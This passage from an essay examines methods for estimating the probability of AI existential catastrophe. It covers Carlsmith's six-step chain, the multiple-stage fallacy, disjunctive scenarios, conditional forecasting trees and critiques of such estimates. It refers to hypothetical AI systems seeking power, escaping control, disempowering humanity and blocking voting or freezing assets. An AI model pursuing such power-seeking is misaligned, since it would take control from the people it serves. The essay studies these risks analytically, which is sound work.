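| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
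| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.1%, which he reported as about 5%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the change, because setting the first step to 100% would raise the product only to 7.9%. He must also have raised some later steps or allowed more for other routes.

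Breaking the scenario into steps shows where people disagree. The superforecasters thought the first three steps together were twice as likely as Carlsmith did, but permanent disempowerment only a tenth as likely. They evidently expected people to build dangerous systems but contain them. They also doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which is partly a question about values.

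Other reviewers disagreed even more. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002%, largely because he gave the third step a 0.1% chance, while Nate Soares put the total above 77%. Estimating the same steps doesn't bring people to the same total, but it helps them see which steps they disagree about.

The superforecasters' median for the whole catastrophe was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. These figures can be consistent, because the median of many people's products can differ from the product of their medians. But two of the 21 superforecasters who first reviewed the report gave totals far above what their own steps implied. One gave 5% with steps that multiply to 0.007%, and the other gave 15% with steps that multiply to 0.4%. They may have been thinking of routes outside the six steps, or they may have set some steps too low. Most of the others gave totals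 close to their products, perhaps because they got those totals by multiplying.

Carlsmith tried to check his result by rewording the argument. A version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%. Two other versions, which describe how humanity stays safe, give about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. A better test would give each version to different people.

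### When multiplying gives too little

Yudkowsky, who had warned that added details make people overrate a scenario, also warned about the opposite mistake, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign might fail and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. That doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but there are reasons to think this method produces estimates that are too low.

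The result is very sensitive to the numbers for the individual steps:

| Chance of each step | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all six happen | 2% | 12% | 38% | 74% |

If a forecaster gives each of six steps a 70% probability when the evidence supports 85%, each error looks modest, but multiplying the steps together gives less than a third of the correct overall probability.

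One way to make this error is to forget that the earlier steps have happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky suggests that Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 at every stage, when he should have asked what he would believe about a Trump who had already won the earlier contests.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has a 95% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 45% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 70% chance, and six of these multiply to 12%. But the correct answer is the average of the two cases:

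(0.95⁶ + 0.45⁶) / 2 ≈ 37%.

The first answer is too low because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control. The chance of the next step should therefore rise, from 70% for the first to 79%, 86%, 90%, 93% and 94%. Multiplying these figures gives 37%. To estimate them correctly, the forecaster has to imagine a world where up to five alarming things have already happened, which many people find difficult.

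People may also be reluctant to give high probabilities. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% can reduce the probability of anything to about 1% by dividing it into 20 steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the 2016 Republican nomination race. In late March, Trump's chance on prediction markets was about 75%, which is consistent with an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without the market price, 90% would sound rash to anyone who had read that people are overconfident. Such readers may be especially prone to the fallacy, and knowing about the conjunction fallacy may make a long list of steps more persuasive to them.

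It isn't clear how much this matters for Carlsmith's estimate. The random errors that Costello and Watts describe pull estimates towards 50%. If an error rate of 5% had affected all six of his figures, correcting for it would change the total only from 5.1% to 5.6%, because two of the steps were below 50%. Failing to take the earlier steps as given could matter much more, as the example with hard and easy AI shows, but there is no good measurement of how often AI forecasters make this mistake.

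Carlsmith acknowledged both problems. He also pointed out that using fewer steps, or estimating the catastrophe directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the objection is to the numbers people put in.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

A chain also gives too low a total probability if catastrophe could happen without some of its steps. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a chain like Carlsmith's a conjunctive model and a set of alternative routes to catastrophe a disjunctive one. Sotala (2016) argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that AI risk is disjunctive, so blocking one pathway wouldn't make people safe.

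*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) warns against focusing too much on any single scenario, such as the familiar one in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala's published chapter describes alternatives at each point in this story. For example, an AI might become dangerous well before it is superintelligent, it could gain the freedom to act in several ways, and there may be many AI systems instead of one.

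A good story can lead a forecaster to badly underestimate the probability of a chain of steps, because the forecaster pictures only the familiar way each step could happen. Suppose each of six steps has a 70% chance of happening in the familiar way and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of happening in another way. Each step then has an 85% chance of happening, and the chance of all six is 38%. A forecaster who counts only the familiar ways would estimate 12%.

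In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He thinks many different failures could each cause a catastrophe, so survival requires a long chain of successes. Six events with an 85% chance each have a 38% chance of all happening, so the chance of disaster would be 38% if disaster required six such events and 62% if survival did.

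Different parts of the problem need different structures. One careless developer might be enough to release a dangerous system, so if ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of a release would be 40%. The system would still have to overcome people's defences, and if it had a 20% chance of succeeding, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 8%. A forecaster therefore has to argue for the structure as well as the numbers. Soares's own figures for three steps (85%, 95% and 95%) multiply to 77%. Much of his disagreement with Carlsmith therefore comes from expecting each step to be likely, not from avoiding multiplication.

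Some catastrophes don't follow all of the steps. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't meet one of his conditions, such as one in which somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He deliberately excluded catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which no AI seeks power. His estimate therefore doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, or much of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. Eli Lifland, later a co-author of AI 2027, reviewed the report and estimated a 30% chance that all six steps happen, but a 35% to 40% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in any way.

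This seriously limits the method as a remedy for good-story bias. Someone who overrates the probability of an AI takeover may correct the mistake by estimating it step by step. But if they also neglect the slow loss of human influence, the steps won't correct that, because a future where no AI seeks power counts as safe in this chain. The corrected estimate might be fair for a takeover but still too low for AI catastrophe as a whole.

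### When adding routes gives too much

Listing every route to catastrophe and combining their probabilities can inflate the total, just as a long chain of steps can shrink it. People who hesitate to assign a step 95% may also hesitate to assign a route 0.5%. Suppose there are 20 independent routes, each with a true chance of 0.5%. The chance of at least one is 9.5%. If a forecaster gives each route 2% because smaller numbers feel overconfident, the total rises to 33%.

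Anyone can also lengthen the list by splitting one route into several. Even when the list is short, experts can overestimate the probabilities of its items, as the physicians in Tel Aviv did. A persuasive writer can therefore make a catastrophe look unlikely by listing what it requires, or likely by listing the ways it could happen.

Forecasters can partly protect themselves by also estimating the overall probability directly and looking for the reason if the two answers differ. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had to say whether multiplying the steps' probabilities gave them a different answer from a direct estimate, and in which direction. This comparison can reveal an inconsistency but not which answer is better.

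### Do other remedies work?

There is better evidence that other remedies change estimates than that they make them more accurate.

A between-subjects design can show whether adding a scenario changes people's estimates, but it needs many participants. Answers about extinction in AI Impacts' surveys had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A panel of 50 experts is too small to show reliably whether a story has changed its members' estimates by that much.

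Support theory predicts that describing safe outcomes in as much detail as disasters will lower the judged risk, and experimental results are consistent with this. But a detailed story about safety cancels the effect of a disaster story only if both raise support by the same factor. If disaster has a support of 2 and safety has 18, the judged risk is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. Descriptions that double both leave it at 10%, while descriptions that add 2 to each raise it to 4 / (4 + 20), or 17%.

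Splitting the catch-all category into specific kinds of catastrophe is the most direct way to keep people from underestimating undramatic ones that nobody has named, but the total probability people assign them may then depend on how many kinds the survey lists. Survey designers could give different groups different lists and report the range of answers, which would show how much the total depends on the list without treating any one list as neutral.

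Asking for frequencies sometimes reduces conjunction errors, but the results depend on the other items on the page. The wording is also awkward for an event that can happen only once, because a forecaster can imagine 100 women like Linda more easily than 100 worlds like ours. The public's answers in odds and percentages showed that a new format can change estimates enormously, but we can't tell from the change which estimates are better.

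### Trees of warning signs

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a different use of steps in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. Participants then named earlier events that would change that probability, usually one after another over several decades, and estimated the chance of extinction if each one happened.

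Unlike a chain, this kind of tree doesn't treat every event as necessary. A forecaster considers what follows if the event happens and what follows if it doesn't, and the two cases have to add up:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction if it happens) + P(no event) × P(extinction if it doesn't).

For example, someone might give a serious warning sign a 10% chance of appearing, and put the risk of extinction at 5.5% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.55% + 0.45%, or 1%. The 0.45% comes from routes that never produce the warning sign, which a chain would leave out.

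The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. They scored a question by how much its answer would change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, on average. A question about an event that would change the estimate greatly but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

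The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the 13 questions had passed a screening of the larger set, while the popular questions were included mainly because many people had answered them. Answering even the best question, about AI causing many deaths and governments responding badly, would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

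One result suggests that breaking a catastrophe into steps can draw attention to undramatic scenarios. The superforecasters' second most informative question was about what the researchers call administrative disempowerment, and the worried experts also found it informative. Examples include AI systems keeping at least 5% of adults in some country from voting in a national election, or freezing the assets of at least 1% of its population for more than a year. These scenarios involve a loss of human influence without a battle or a villain, and a forecaster who pictured only a sudden takeover might never have thought of them. But the tree still ends in extinction, so a permanent loss of influence that left people alive would count only as a warning sign.

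The study also found the conjunction fallacy among people forecasting human extinction from AI. Their first answers often made extinction together with an earlier event more probable than extinction overall. Someone might give extinction a 1% chance, then give a warning sign a 20% chance and extinction a 10% chance if the sign appears, which makes that route alone 2% likely. Seven of the eight forecasters were officially superforecasters, so a strong record doesn't seem to prevent the error. McCaslin and colleagues don't report how often it happened, and they attribute it to the difficulty of conditional forecasts, not to the appeal of a story. Writing the numbers in a tree makes the contradiction easy to see, but removing it makes the forecast coherent, not necessarily accurate.

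Nobody knows yet whether the trees improve accuracy. The first questions resolve in 2030, and even then researchers will learn only whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. The method also takes a lot of work, and there is little experimental evidence on how to get good conditional forecasts from people.

### What if the numbers are unreliable either way?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no way of asking for these forecasts would make them reliable enough to use in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can combine observations of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the rate of large ones. A forecaster with neither records nor a reliable theory can only offer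 a judgment, which others might trust because of the forecaster's past accuracy.

Some argue that human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events and no adequate theory, so forecasts of it rest on judgment alone. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. Breaking the forecast into steps doesn't remove the reliance on judgment, because nobody has records of how often powerful AI systems disempower humanity after causing a trillion dollars of damage. But it may isolate a few steps that ordinary evidence can inform, such as whether companies will want to build such systems.

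Past accuracy doesn't help much either, in their view, because the usual scores barely penalize overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably identify the better forecaster.

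The problem is less hopeless than this suggests, because few of those imaginary questions concern rare events. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and those forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of overestimating rare events by asking about many of them. They would still have to argue that a habit measured on earthquakes or coups also applies to AI, and here Narayanan and Kapoor's objection remains strong.

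They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a higher number, since some scoring rules give an unlimited penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. The second point is less convincing. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the middle value is 0.1% but the average is 3.4%. Reporting the average isn't a bias, because it is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs.

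Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use such numbers to justify restricting AI development, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. The reader added that governments should also want policies that work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor do give a reason for treating overestimates and underestimates of the risk differently, which is that a state owes people a justification before it limits their freedom. That principle puts the burden of proof on the state, but it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be true.

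How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose people's estimates of the chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster run from 0.4% to 3%, and a policy would halve that chance. If the policy costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.2%, so everyone in that range should support it. If it costs $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above 20%, so nobody in that range should support it. But if it costs $100 billion, the threshold is 2%, which falls within the range, so whether the policy is worthwhile depends on whose estimate is used.
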